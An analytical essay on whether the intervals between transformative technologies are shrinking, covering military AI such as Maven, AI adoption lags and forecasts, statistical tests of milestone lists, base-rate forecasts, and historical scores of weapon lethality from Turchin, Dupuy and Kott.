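Military use of AI began before ChatGPT. The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to pick out objects in drone footage. Its successor, Palantir's Maven Smart System, puts satellite images, video and other intelligence on one screen and helps staff choose targets. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that an American army corps using it needed about 20 people for targeting work comparable to that done by a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps had practised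 in exercises for several years.

The best-documented large-scale use came in the US-Israeli war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Newsweek reported in November that Maven had helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports quoting American officials attribute the strike to out-of-date intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was to blame.

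Maven was reportedly running Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a person makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part Claude had played in the Minab strike, if any.

The Iran war began nine years after Project Maven started. The number of targets struck shows how fast the Americans could work, but not how many they would have struck without the software or how much AI affected the course of the war.

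### The four measures for AI

| Measure | AI | Counted from and to |
|---|---|---|
| Transition interval | 49 years | Personal computer (1973) to ChatGPT (2022) |
| Gestation lag | 5–64 years | The transformer (2017) or an early trainable neural network, the perceptron (1958), to ChatGPT |
| Spread lag | Days for users, 4–14 months for developers | ChatGPT's release to first use abroad, and leading American models to Chinese equivalents |
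| Transformation lag | At least 4 years | ChatGPT to large effects on output, which have not yet appeared |

AI's spread lags are shorter than those of any earlier technology, even after allowing for the difference between access and volume. Its gestation lag is short only if measured from the transformer. Its transformation lag has not ended, and there is serious dispute over whether it will last as long as it did for steam and electricity.

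### Will the old delays apply?

A survey of AI researchers seems to forecast the delay directly. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the research institute RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) separate what AI can do from its deployment and from the change it makes to society. They cite the survey's median dates of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. They explain that full automation also requires economic deployment, so the 69 years between the dates would be a kind of transformation lag.

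That reading is mistaken. For both questions, Katja Grace and colleagues, who ran the survey in 2023, told respondents to consider whether automation was feasible and ignore whether anyone had adopted it. The gap mainly shows that people give much later dates for automating "occupations" than "tasks", even though an occupation consists of tasks. It is almost no evidence about deployment.

#### Institutions set the pace

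Narayanan and Kapoor base their case on what happens after a laboratory produces a better model. Developers must build products with it, a few users must find out where the products fail, and organisations must change their rules and routines. These steps are slower than AI research, and slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Their example is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had looked accurate in the developer's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

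Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI's economic effects will take decades and that a growing share of jobs will consist of supervising it. The evidence to 2026 mostly fits. Nearly four years after ChatGPT's release, use of agents is rare in most business functions and productivity growth is ordinary. But if they expected use to remain light, they were too cautious, because the share of work hours spent using AI has already passed the range they quoted.

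In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the winner in past industrial revolutions was the country that used a general-purpose technology most widely, rather than the one that invented it or dominated the newest industry. In his account, how fast a country absorbed such a technology depended on training large numbers of ordinary engineers. Around 1900, for instance, Germany led in chemistry, but the United States trained more mechanical engineers and spread machine production through more of its economy.

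Ding expects the same of AI, with its effects felt over decades and the United States better placed than China to spread it. The United States comes 21st in Microsoft's ranking, which seems to conflict with this, but the ranking counts people who open chatbots, while Ding cares about skilled use across industries. The evidence better supports Ding's emphasis on training. In Ireland, which ranks third, 63% of workers used AI at work in 2026, but only 40% of those surveyed said they had had enough training or guidance, according to *Ireland rises to third globally for AI adoption* (Goron, 2026).

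#### AI that installs itself

The reply is that AI, unlike earlier technologies, could help with its own adoption. An electric motor could not redesign the factory around it, but an AI that can do office work could read a firm's documents, write the software that connects it to other systems and teach the staff to use it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that today's models need a lot of tedious work before a business can use them. A "drop-in remote worker", which would use a computer as a new employee does, would need very little. He expects such systems to arrive before most firms have finished adapting to the weaker ones, so the economic effects could be small for years and then come suddenly. If he is right, the slow adoption of today's models is poor evidence that later ones will also spread slowly.

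The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel infers that if AI is spreading slowly through offices, it still lacks abilities that human workers have. He argues that companies hire people all the time, even though they can't be sure how good a candidate is. An AI with a person's abilities would be easier to take on, since it could read all the company's files in minutes and the employer could copy one that had already done well. Narayanan and Kapoor instead attribute the slow spread to institutions.

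*AI 2027* (2025), a month-by-month scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is the most detailed forecast. In the scenario, AI first automates AI research, and the resulting systems, far more capable than people, then plan the conversion of the economy. Competing governments create zones with few regulations, where the AIs direct human workers to convert existing factories to making robots, much as American car makers switched to aircraft in the Second World War. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by researchers at Forethought, an institute in Oxford, describes a similar order of events, in which AI raises output by directing human labour before there are enough robots.

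In Kokotajlo's scenario, institutions are delaying AI for now. In late 2026 the job market for junior programmers is troubled, and the American defence department signs contracts with the leading AI company but integrates its systems slowly because of bureaucracy. The fall in young developers' employment fits the first forecast. The defence forecast looks too cautious if Claude was already part of Maven in the first days of a war. In early 2026 Kokotajlo's group graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

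#### What 2026 can settle

Both sides expected modest economic effects by now, so ordinary productivity figures from 2026 can't show which is right. More useful evidence comes from the first agents on general sale. OpenAI introduced its agents, called dots, in September 2026. Each has its own remote computer, browses websites as a person would, and can sign in to a user's accounts with permission. Firms don't have to rebuild their software for them, and OpenAI turned them on by default for its large corporate customers. This is roughly the mechanism Aschenbrenner described.

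People and institutions still slow dots down, but the delays are short. Users have to confirm every payment a dot makes. Subscribers in the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland had to wait until December, a delay of less than three months, probably because of regulation. Dots became available quickly, but it will take longer to learn whether companies use them for important work.

Agents' scores on tests of ability have also risen faster than their use. On Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on tasks done by typing commands to a computer, the success rate rose from 20% in 2025 to 77.3% in the Stanford index of April 2026. On OSWorld, which tests the use of ordinary desktop programs, agents scored 66.3%, against about 72% for people. If only a lack of ability held back adoption, as Patel argues, agents should have spread quickly from around that time. Firms may need a few more months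 to respond, or the benchmarks may leave out skills a good employee needs, such as learning on the job.

The most informative figure would be the time between a firm buying an AI system and earning more from it. If AI can integrate itself into firms, this time should fall with each generation of models, even in firms that reorganise little. If Narayanan, Kapoor and Ding are right, it should depend mainly on the firm and its staff. Nobody seems to have measured it across many firms.

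Physical limits could slow AI even if software agents integrate themselves perfectly. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) estimates a 0.4% chance that AI will do nearly all human work cheaply by 2043, by multiplying the probabilities of ten steps. Three of the steps concern equipment. The paper gives a 16% chance that running such an AI will cost less than $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person, a 60% chance that cheap and capable robots will exist in quantity, and a 46% chance that the world will build enough chips and power stations. Multiplying these three gives about 4%, even if every other step succeeds.

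The 16% estimate looks too low for office work now that a personal agent comes with a $20 monthly subscription, though today's agents do far less than a full-time employee. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based it partly on the computing power of the human brain, and say they could be off by a factor of 10,000 in either direction. The need for robots and power stations is harder to dismiss, because someone still has to build a warehouse even when an AI can write its software in an afternoon.

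## How much the intervals depend on the dates chosen

The table puts eight technologies side by side, in order of arrival. Figures are in years unless the table gives another unit.

| Technology | Transition interval | Gestation lag | Spread lag | Transformation lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bronze | 1,400–2,000, to iron | 350–2,300 | 700–1,200 | 1,000–1,300 |
| Iron | 1,800–2,200, to gunpowder | 500–1,000 | 400–800 | 300–600 |
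| Gunpowder | 1,050–1,150, to nuclear weapons | 230–490 | 40–520 | 15–125 |
| Steam | 170, to electricity | 69 | 75–119 | 118 |
| Electricity | 91, to personal computers | 51 | 49 | 40 |
| Nuclear weapons | 77, to AI | 7–11 | 4–61 | days to 15 |
| Personal computers | 49, to AI | 26 | 14 | 22 |
| AI | – | 5–64 | days (users), 4–14 months (developers) | at least 4 |

The lags mostly fall from top to bottom, which fits the popular argument. The transition intervals are harder to interpret because the column mixes two series. Gunpowder's interval runs to nuclear weapons, skipping steam and electricity, while steam's runs to electricity. A single series of all eight technologies would have bronze at 3300 BC, iron at 1200 BC, gunpowder at AD 1044, steam at 1712, electricity at 1882, nuclear weapons at 1945, personal computers at 1973 and AI at 2022. The intervals would then be 2,100, 2,243, 668,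 170, 63, 28 and 49 years. They shorten from the second to the sixth, but the second is longer than the first and the seventh is longer than the sixth.

### Four technologies dated nine ways

The popular argument often includes only bronze, iron, gunpowder and nuclear weapons, which gives three intervals. The next table gives the length of each interval for different choices of dates. There is no year zero, so 1200 BC to AD 1044 is 1,200 + 1,044 − 1 = 2,243 years.

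The last row comes from *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* by the physicist Theodore Modis (2025). Modis sorted 128 milestones in human history into 14 clusters and dated them by when society began to feel their effects. Iron shares a cluster with the Buddha, Euclid and the Roman Empire, so its date is the cluster's average, about 480 BC.

| Dates used (otherwise as in the first row) | Bronze to iron | Iron to gunpowder | Gunpowder to nuclear weapons |
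|---|---|---|---|
| Bronze 3300 BC, iron 1200 BC, first gunpowder formulas for weapons 1044, nuclear test 1945 | 2,100 | 2,243 | 901 |
| Gunpowder known to alchemists, about 850 | 2,100 | 2,049 | 1,095 |
| Guns decisive in war, about 1500 | 2,100 | 2,699 | 445 |
| Penn State's dates for the metals, 3500 and 1000 BC | 2,500 | 2,043 | 901 |
| Regular use of the metals, 2900 and 1300 BC | 1,600 | 2,343 | 901 |
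| Earliest specimens: bronze 4650 BC, smelted iron 1900 BC, gunpowder 850 | 2,750 | 2,749 | 1,095 |
| Iron from Sivagalai in Tamil Nadu, 3345 BC | none | 4,388 | 901 |
| China only: 1700 BC, 900 BC, 1044, 1964 | 800 | 1,943 | 920 |
| Modis's clusters: 2650 BC, 480 BC, 1458, 1951 | 2,171 | 1,936 | 493 |

The second interval is longer than the first in five of the nine rows. In two of the other four, it is shorter by only 51 years in one and one year in the other, differences too small to be meaningful when the dates are uncertain by centuries. So the claim that the intervals have shrunk ever since the Bronze Age depends on which dates are chosen.

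The gap between gunpowder and nuclear weapons depends less on the dates chosen. It is at least 45% shorter than the gap between iron and gunpowder in every row, and it is the shortest of the three in seven rows. The exceptions are China, where iron followed bronze quickly, and Sivagalai, where there is no gap between bronze and iron because iron comes 45 years before bronze.

The difference in gestation lags depends even less on the dates chosen. Gunpowder took at least 230 years to go from formula to effective weapon, while nuclear weapons took at most 11, and no reasonable choice of dates would eliminate this twentyfold difference.

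### What counts as arrival, and where

Press coverage of the Tamil Nadu finds shows how easily a first specimen can be compared with common use. The BBC compared the date of the earliest iron objects from Tamil Nadu with the century when people in Anatolia worked iron on a significant scale, about 600 years after they first smelted it.

First specimens also depend on where archaeologists have dug. Parth Chauhan told the BBC that many regions of the world have not been properly researched. At least 27 Indian sites outside the latest digs have early iron, some of it about 4,200 years old. A new find can only make a first date earlier, so the ancient dates in the series keep changing while the 1945 date for nuclear weapons stays fixed.

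The definition allows several reasonable dates for gunpowder's arrival in Europe. Bacon's recipe and the first cannon provide two, and *Cavalry to Computer*, by the military analyst Andrew Krepinevich in The National Interest, gives three later milestones. In the 1420s, artillery began to make far more besieged cities surrender. Muskets that could pierce plate armour followed in the 1550s, and the Swedish king Gustavus Adolphus combined guns, pikes and cavalry in the 1630s. Counting from the last of these leaves only about 315 years until the atomic bomb.

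The world series also dates each technology from the place where it first appeared. The date for bronze comes from the Near East, the date for gunpowder from China and the date for the atomic bomb from the United States, so no single society experienced the intervals in the table's first row. In China the three intervals were 800, 1,943 and 920 years. Regions that skipped the Bronze Age, such as southern India, have no first interval.

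### Which technologies go on the list

In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked whether trends like Kurzweil's came from connecting an arbitrary selection of milestones.

Adding steam (1712) and high explosives, which start with Alfred Nobel's dynamite (1867), changes the intervals to 2,100, 2,243, 668, 155 and 78 years, which seem to shrink sharply towards the present. Adding three old military technologies instead, chariots with spoked wheels (about 2000 BC), cavalry (about 900 BC) and stirrups (about AD 300), gives intervals of 1,300, 800, 300, 1,199, 744 and 901 years, with no clear trend. The gap before nuclear weapons is then no longer the shortest, and is longer than the one before it. The most robust result about the intervals, that this last gap is the shortest, therefore holds for any reasonable change of dates but not for every change to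 the list of technologies.

With both groups included, the intervals are 1,300, 800, 300, 1,199, 744, 668, 155 and 78 years, and mostly shrink again. This somewhat supports the popular argument, but the list could just as well leave out stirrups, or include the longbow and the steel-hulled warship.

Historians also disagree about how finely to divide the same events. Krepinevich counts as many as ten military revolutions since the fourteenth century, several of which involve gunpowder. MacGregor Knox and Williamson Murray count five since about 1618, ending with nuclear weapons. In the Modern War Institute's *On the Precipice of a New Era of Warfare*, the American officer John Morris groups those five into two longer "paradigms", with a break at the First World War. Clifford Rogers, in *The Military Revolutions of the Hundred Years’ War*, replaces the single "Military Revolution" of earlier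 historians with a series, in which each revolution was an attempt to correct an imbalance left by the one before.

Krepinevich's intervals don't shrink steadily either. Roughly 80 years separate the rise of infantry, around 1340, from the artillery of the 1420s, but about 160 years separate Gustavus Adolphus from the armies of revolutionary France. After that the gaps get much shorter.

### Why the recent past looks crowded

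In *Increasing Evolvability Considered as a Large-Scale Trend in Evolution*, Peter Turney gives three reasons for caution about apparent acceleration. Records of recent times are better, there are more people to innovate, and nobody has an objective threshold for what counts as an innovation. Unlike the other two, a larger population could make innovation really go faster. Turney still thinks that cultural evolution is speeding up.

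Modis's clusters show the effect of good records. One cluster contains the wheel, writing, bronze, the Giza pyramid and Hammurabi's laws, which span about 1,700 years, while the internet and AI each have their own cluster, 28 years apart. Some of the shrinking in the intervals also comes from the method, because Modis sorted the milestones into time bins that get wider further into the past. Two ancient events therefore have to be much further apart than two recent ones to count separately.

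Modis has considered whether the exponential pattern might be an illusion. When someone told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the internet, he wondered whether anyone would remember either in a thousand years, and suggested that forgetting alone could produce such a pattern. He answers that people probably still remember the very greatest milestones, and that they have had too little time to forget any since the Renaissance. This addresses forgotten milestones, but not recent ones that people overrate.

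The journalist Kevin Drum found a related problem in one of Kurzweil's charts, which plots the gap between major inventions against the time before the present, with both scales logarithmic. In *The Singularity* (Washington Monthly, 2005), Drum noted that the chart ended about 30 years before it was published. Extending the trend to the publication date implied that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart.

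Kurzweil replied that nobody can validly extend such a chart, because its logarithmic time axis can't run into the future. He said the chart shows only that change has accelerated in the past, and that a forecast needs an ordinary time axis. He is right about the axis, but his point also weakens the chart as evidence about the past. A straight line at 45 degrees means that each gap is proportional to its distance from the present, so the gaps shrink towards whatever day the chart-maker counts back from.

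In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) makes a similar complaint about exponential change. If the pattern had continued, 2025 would have had more milestones than the entire twentieth century, and Modis thought in 2012 that events at such a pace were already overdue. AI advanced quickly in 2025, but few historians would rank that year above the whole twentieth century, which brought antibiotics, flight and the atomic bomb.

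### Three intervals are too few

Four technologies give three intervals, which can come in six orders. If the order were random, each interval would be shorter than the last one time in six, or 17% of the time. Statisticians usually want a pattern that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, so three intervals are too few to meet that standard, even if they shrink every time. Four shrinking intervals would just meet it, at one in 24, or 4%.

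The list with steam and dynamite has five intervals, and only one pair is out of order (2,100 and 2,243). Five of the 120 possible orders do at least as well, or 4% again. For the list of nine military and industrial technologies, the share is under 1%. But the calculation assumes that the list-maker chose the items without regard to their dates. Anyone can make the result look significant by adding enough nineteenth-century inventions.

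### The interval that has not ended

Nobody knows whether the interval that began in 1945 has ended. It lasted about a year if the next transition was the electronic computer, since the American army announced ENIAC in February 1946. It lasted 12 years if the transition was spaceflight, which began with Sputnik in 1957, and 77 years if it was ChatGPT, released in 2022. If none of these counts as a transition, the interval has lasted 81 years so far.

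An unfinished interval of 81 years is compatible with continued shrinking, since it is far below 901 or 445. It is also compatible with a wait of several more centuries. Suppose a forecaster assumes that each interval shrinks in the same proportion as the last. With gunpowder at 1044, the sum is

901 × (901 / 2,243) ≈ 362 years,

which puts the next transition in 2307. With gunpowder at 1500, it is

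445 × (445 / 2,699) ≈ 73 years,

which puts it in 2018. Someone who already believes that AI is the next transition will naturally prefer the second date, although the choice has nothing to do with AI.

Modis measures how much a milestone added to the complexity of human society by the time until the next one, so he also can't calculate AI's contribution from the data until another milestone follows it.

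A list of military revolutions drawn up in 1994 might well have included one that a list drawn up today would drop. After the Gulf War of 1991, many military writers thought that a revolution based on satellites and digital technology had begun, and Krepinevich expected much more of it to come. Some thirty years later, Morris judged that these innovations had not changed the framework of war, because American forces in Afghanistan and Iraq still faced as much uncertainty as before. Morris now asks whether drones and AI belong to a new paradigm.

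### What a fair list would need

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, point out that there is no agreed method for studying such long stretches of history. They partly blame historians and social scientists, who have mostly ignored the subject. To make a fair list, a researcher would set the rules before looking up any dates.

The rules would have to set a threshold, such as use by most of the leading armies or in most industries of the largest economies. They would have to use one kind of date throughout, either the first specimen or regular use, for either the whole world or a single region. They would also have to define when two related inventions count as one. Ideally, the people choosing the items would not know what the list was for, and would stop some decades before the present so that they did not have to judge inventions still in the news.

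No such list seems to exist. A partial substitute is to look only at a period with good records throughout. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone reproduce a list, based on work by Robert Ayres, of five technological transformations since the first industrial revolution. They begin in 1770, 1825, 1860, 1930 and 1980, so the intervals are 55, 35, 70 and 50 years and don't shrink over time. But Ayres was writing about "long waves", the theory that economic growth surges roughly every half century, which may have influenced the choice of dates.

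### Base rates from lists

The simplest forecast from a list is a base rate, the number of transitions divided by the time they took. It assumes no trend at all. If *r* is the number of transitions per year, the chance of at least one in the next 25 years is

1 − e^(−25*r*).

In the table, the first transition on each list only starts the clock, and the time runs to 2026.

| List | Later transitions | Years | Transitions per century | Chance of another within 25 years |
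|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agricultural and industrial revolutions | 1 | about 12,000 | 0.01 | 0.2% |
| Bronze, iron, gunpowder, nuclear weapons | 3 | 5,325 | 0.06 | 1.4% |
| Morris's paradigms of warfare | 1 | 408 | 0.2 | 6% |
| Knox and Murray's military revolutions | 4 | 408 | 1.0 | 22% |
| Krepinevich's military revolutions | 9 | about 690 | 1.3 | 28% |
| Ayres's technological transformations | 4 | 256 | 1.6 | 32% |

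The highest rate is nearly 200 times the lowest. Part of the difference is justified, because a new agricultural revolution would be a much bigger event than a new way of organising armies. But Morris's rate is a quarter of Knox and Murray's, even though both describe the same four centuries of war.

Base rates also treat all years alike, although a year in the Bronze Age produced much less new technology than a year does now. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021), an analysis for Open Philanthropy, corrects for this by weighting years. When years are weighted by technological progress in the leading countries, the nearly seven thousand years from 5000 BC to 1956 count as much as 139 years like those since 1956. They count as 168 years when weighted by world population and 220 when weighted by economic growth.

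The correction greatly raises the estimate. Davidson assumes that two transformative events have happened and that the chance of one in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. This gives a chance of about one in 130 a year today, or 18% within 25 years, compared with 0.2% in the table for a list that also contains two events. Davidson uses one in 130 only as an upper limit for AI, because the next transformative technology might be something else.

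The forecast Davidson wanted was for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and as cheaply. He began with a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, by which the chance of success after *n* failures is 1/(*n* + 2). Counting each year of AI research from 1956 to 2020 as a failure gives 1/66 for the next year and 20% by 2036. But the rule also implies that researchers had a 50% chance of success in their first year, which is absurd. Davidson's version replaces the 2 with a larger number *N*, so that the chance is

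1 / (*N* + *n*),

and 1/*N* is the chance of success in the first year. He chose *N* by looking at lists of past inventions, ambitious research fields and mathematical conjectures, and favoured values between 100 and 1,000. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 8.9% if *N* is 100, 4.2% if it is 300 and 1.5% if it is 1,000.

The starting date matters too. With *N* at 100, counting failures from 5000 BC instead of 1956 lowers the chance from 8.9% to 0.2%, and weighting the years raises it to between 4 and 5%. After also allowing for growth in the number of researchers and in computing power, Davidson settled on 8%, with a plausible range of 1 to 18%.

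He deliberately ignored what AI systems could do, as if the forecaster had been isolated since 1956 and told only how much effort was going into the field. That made the estimate a reasonable starting point in 2021. Five years later, what AI systems can do is much better evidence about AGI than any list of past inventions.

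## Measuring what weapons can do

A list of inventions gives the crossbow and the atomic bomb equal weight, despite the difference in their destructive power. Some researchers have instead scored military capability, either by century or by weapon. Their results range from a steady rise over five thousand years to almost no growth before 1800 and a sharp rise afterward.

### Counting technologies

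The broadest attempt is *Rise of the war machines* by Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021). They used Seshat, a databank of historical and archaeological records, to check which of 46 military technologies each of 373 societies had. The societies come from 35 regions around the world, each about 100 kilometres square, and the records run century by century from the Neolithic to the Industrial Revolution. A technology counted only if people used it on a significant scale, so a few early specimens can't distort the dates. The team sorted the technologies into six categories (metals, projectiles, hand weapons, armour, animals and fortifications) and combined them into one score.

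From the fourth millennium BC on, most of the leading regions rose together at an almost constant pace, although some regions lost technologies for a time. Regions that joined late rose much faster until they caught up. Viewed alone, Sogdiana, in what is now Uzbekistan, accelerated rapidly, but it was mostly catching up with places that already had the weapons.

To find out what drove the scores, Turchin and colleagues fitted an equation that predicts a region's score from conditions a century earlier. In simplified form, it is

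score = *a* + *b*₁ × (last century's score) + *b*₂ × (last century's score)² + effects of other conditions + error.

Using earlier conditions ensures that a supposed cause at least comes before its effect. The coefficients are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely a quantity varies. A region one standard deviation higher on the use of iron and cavalry scored 0.047 standard deviations higher a century later. The coefficient is 0.039 for world population, 0.037 for speaking a language related to those of high-scoring societies, and 0.027 for closeness to the Silk Routes across Asia. For crop yields it is 0.020, but that result did not hold in all the checks.

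These effects are small, but they accumulate because regions' scores carry over from one century to the next (*b*₁ is 1.043). The equation explains 96% of the variation in scores, or 72% without past scores and related languages.

Neither the size of a state nor the sophistication of its government made a detectable difference. Arabia had no great empire in the early first millennium AD, but it adopted much of the weaponry used elsewhere in Eurasia around AD 300, as trade connected it to Rome and Persia.

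The result for iron and cavalry is more robust than the result for world population. World population is the same number for every region in any given century, and it grew over the whole period, so it could be a proxy for anything else that was growing worldwide. The score includes metals and animals, which could make the argument about iron and cavalry circular, but the findings barely changed when the team left both categories out.

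#### The ceiling

A society with all 46 technologies has the highest possible score, and nothing it invents later can raise it. A yes-or-no entry for handheld firearms would give a matchlock and a machine gun the same point. Tests of AI also have a maximum score, so they can't measure any improvement after a system reaches 100%.

The equation shows signs of this. The coefficient on the squared score, *b*₂, is negative (−0.175), so high-scoring regions gained less in the next century than their other circumstances would predict. This would happen if those regions were running out of items to acquire, but a real slowdown would also make the coefficient negative.

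Extending the list to the present would not solve the problem, because how fast the score rose would depend largely on how many modern items were added. Hariri and Wingender's *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816-2023* records when each country adopted 29 more recent arms technologies. Combining their list with Seshat's would require deciding how many medieval items a modern one should count as.

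The steady pace is better evidence for the early centuries, when even the leaders had few of the 46 technologies and so were far from the ceiling. It suggests that weapons development did not keep speeding up from the Bronze Age onwards, which agrees with the long gap between iron and gunpowder.

### Scoring lethality

Trevor Dupuy, a retired American colonel, tried to score how much harm each weapon could do. His method is in the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization's *Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (1964), a study for the US Army. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Scoring Weapons And Aggregation In Trevor Dupuy’s Combat Models* (2018), his group made its own scores because other organisations had documented theirs so poorly. For most weapons, the formula is

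index = *r* × *n* × *e* × (1 + √*d*) × *a* × *q*,

where *r* is the number of blows or shots in an hour, *n* the number of people each could hit and *e* the chance that a hit disables someone. The range in thousands of yards is *d*, and *a* and *q* are accuracy and reliability. For a longbow, Dupuy's figures give

100 × 1 × 0.3 × 1.5 × 0.8 × 0.95 ≈ 34.

For each tank or aircraft, he added up the scores of the weapons on board, multiplied the total by the square root of its speed, and adjusted for its ability to survive hits.

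| Weapon | Lethality index |
|---|---|
| Sword or pike | 20 |
| Longbow | 34 |
| Arquebus (early handgun) | 10 |
| Flintlock musket, 18th century | 47 |
| Rifle, mid-19th century | 154 |
| Magazine rifle, 1903 | 778 |
| Machine gun, First World War | 12,730 |
| French 75 mm field gun | 340,000 |
| Fighter-bomber, Second World War | 3,037,900 |
| 20-kiloton atomic bomb | 48,550,000 |

The flintlock scores little more than twice as high as the sword, while the atomic bomb scores a million times as high as the flintlock. Artillery scores began to rise before the Industrial Revolution. A cannon firing 12-pound shot scored 43 in the sixteenth century and 3,970 in the eighteenth.

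The arquebus scores half as much as the sword, yet armies adopted it, partly because gunners needed much less training than archers, a factor the formula leaves out.

Dupuy acknowledged that he had chosen the range formula "somewhat arbitrarily and intuitively". His most important assumption was that the targets stand packed together, with four square feet each, so one shell from the French gun hits 675 people. If each shell hit only one person, the gun would score about 500, less than the magazine rifle.

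The bomb's score is the number of people who could stand, packed this densely, in its blast area. That is more than 300 times the number who died at Hiroshima. Dupuy noted that multiplying up from a ton of TNT would give two billion, about 40 times as much. His index also gives the bomb only 16 times the fighter-bomber's score, although the bomb's force per kilogram was thousands of times that of earlier explosives.

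*The Search for signals of technological activities in the galaxy* (2010) describes a measure similar to Dupuy's, a lethality coefficient that rose 60-million-fold in a hundred years, and treats this as exponential growth. At a steady exponential rate, the coefficient would have doubled about every four years. Most of the increase in Dupuy's scores instead comes in a few large steps, when a new kind of weapon arrives.

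### Why casualties did not rise in step

Dupuy knew that real soldiers move and spread out, so he added up the scores of all the weapons in a typical force of 100,000 men in each of four wars and compared each total with the area the force occupied.

| War | Total index (millions) | Area (square miles) | Index per square mile (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Napoleonic Wars | 5.5 | 8 | 0.7 |
| American Civil War | 14.3 | 10 | 1.4 |
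| First World War | 232.8 | 140 | 1.7 |
| Second World War | 1,280.5 | 1,727 | 0.7 |

The total index rose about 230-fold between Napoleon and the Second World War, but the area rose more than 200-fold, so lethality per square mile ended up almost where it began. It more than doubled in between because, according to Dupuy, armies in the Civil War and the First World War had not yet adapted to their new weapons.

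Loss rates changed far less than the index. In an average Napoleonic battle, the winners had 15% of their men killed or wounded and the losers 20%. Losses were 14% in the Civil War, 20.5% in the First World War and 18% in the Second. The world war figures come from single days of intense fighting, so they aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones, and Dupuy himself doubted them.

He also tried to check the index against casualties in battle. The mid-nineteenth-century rifle scores 3.3 times as high as the flintlock, but in eight Civil War battles the average rifle or musket caused only 1.84 times as many casualties as a musket had in eight Napoleonic ones, partly because armies now fought at longer range. A Napoleonic cannon caused 3.4 times as many casualties as a Civil War one. These casualty ratios depend on rough assumptions about which weapons caused which wounds.

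Armies could spread out only so far, because a thinly spread army needs reserves that can reach any threatened point. Dupuy suggested that reserves should arrive within about four hours. In the First World War they took far longer, which helps explain why breakthroughs were so rare and so hard to stop.

According to the main volume of the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization's report, armies took about 20 years, even in favourable conditions, to get from the first experimental adoption of a weapon to full mastery of it. That delay had hardly changed in a century, although new weapons were arriving faster and faster. The atomic bomb was the only weapon whose invention alone had changed the balance of power. The others did so through new tactics, such as the German combination of tanks and aircraft in 1940.

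### Scores set by judgement

Ian Morris, a historian and archaeologist, scored war-making capacity as one of four parts of an index of social development, along with energy use, city size and information technology. He gave the West in 2000 the maximum of 250 points and scored every earlier society against that. The West gets about 5 points for 1900 and less than one for any date before 1800.

When everything is scaled to 2000, all of ancient and medieval warfare takes up less than half a per cent of the scale. The difference between a Bronze Age army and a Roman legion is invisible on an ordinary chart, but a logarithmic chart of the same scores would show it.

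Critics have called Morris's scores too subjective, especially for military technology. Turchin and colleagues give this as a reason for using a checklist, and cite a review by the historian Kenneth Pomeranz. The criticism is fair, since no formula can settle whether the West was 50 times as powerful in 2000 as in 1900, rather than 20 or 200 times. With any of these figures, the twentieth century would still show a steep rise. But a modest change of opinion could reverse the small differences between earlier periods.

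In the interview *Ian Morris on whether deep history says we're heading for an intelligence explosion*, Morris says that societies lost more points in later collapses than in earlier ones, but recovered faster.

### Physical performance

Speed, energy and accuracy have units, so measuring them needs less judgement. In *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past* (2019), Kott, then chief scientist of the US Army's research laboratory, studied direct-fire weapons, which soldiers aim at targets they can see. The study covers 1300 to 2015 and includes archers, musketeers, horse-drawn guns and tanks. His measure is mainly the energy a weapon can direct at a target per unit of time, divided by the mass of the whole system, including the soldier or vehicle.

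This quantity doubled about every 60 years before the 1830s and about every 15 years afterwards. At those rates it grew roughly 450-fold in the first five centuries and 5,000-fold in the next 180 years. The Dupuy Institute's *Technological Advancement Lessons from History?* (2020) describes Kott's work as, in many respects, Dupuy's graph brought forward in time. But Kott's curve has no sharp jump in 1945 because it leaves out bombs, missiles and artillery that fires over the horizon.

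Kott argues that new kinds of weapon keep the curve steady. For example, smoothbore muskets improved little between the mid-1600s and the early 1800s, and then rifles took over. However, he concedes in Defense One's *This Formula Predicts Soldier Firepower in 2050* (2019) that his model can't predict advances such as directed energy.

#### A measure fitted to its own trend

Energy alone does not always give a tidy result. Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2019), in *Discovering a Regularity*, collected more than 120 infantry weapons from about 1200 onwards, mostly Western, and found no regular trend in the energy of their projectiles. They therefore combined projectile speed, projectile mass, range and rate of fire, and let a computer choose the weights and the growth curve together so that the two matched. Their preferred curve is

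log₁₀(score) = 1 + 0.00000827 × (year − 1200)².

The doubling time on this curve shortens smoothly over eight centuries. It was about 91 years in 1400, 30 years in 1800 and 23 years in 2000.

The result is regular partly because the weights could be adjusted to make it so. Kott and colleagues call the score a "Figure of Regularity" and leave open whether it measures performance. The doubling times also depend on the team's choice to fix the exponent on projectile speed at 2, to resemble the formula for kinetic energy. Setting it at 1 would halve all the exponents and fit the data equally well, but every doubling time would be twice as long.

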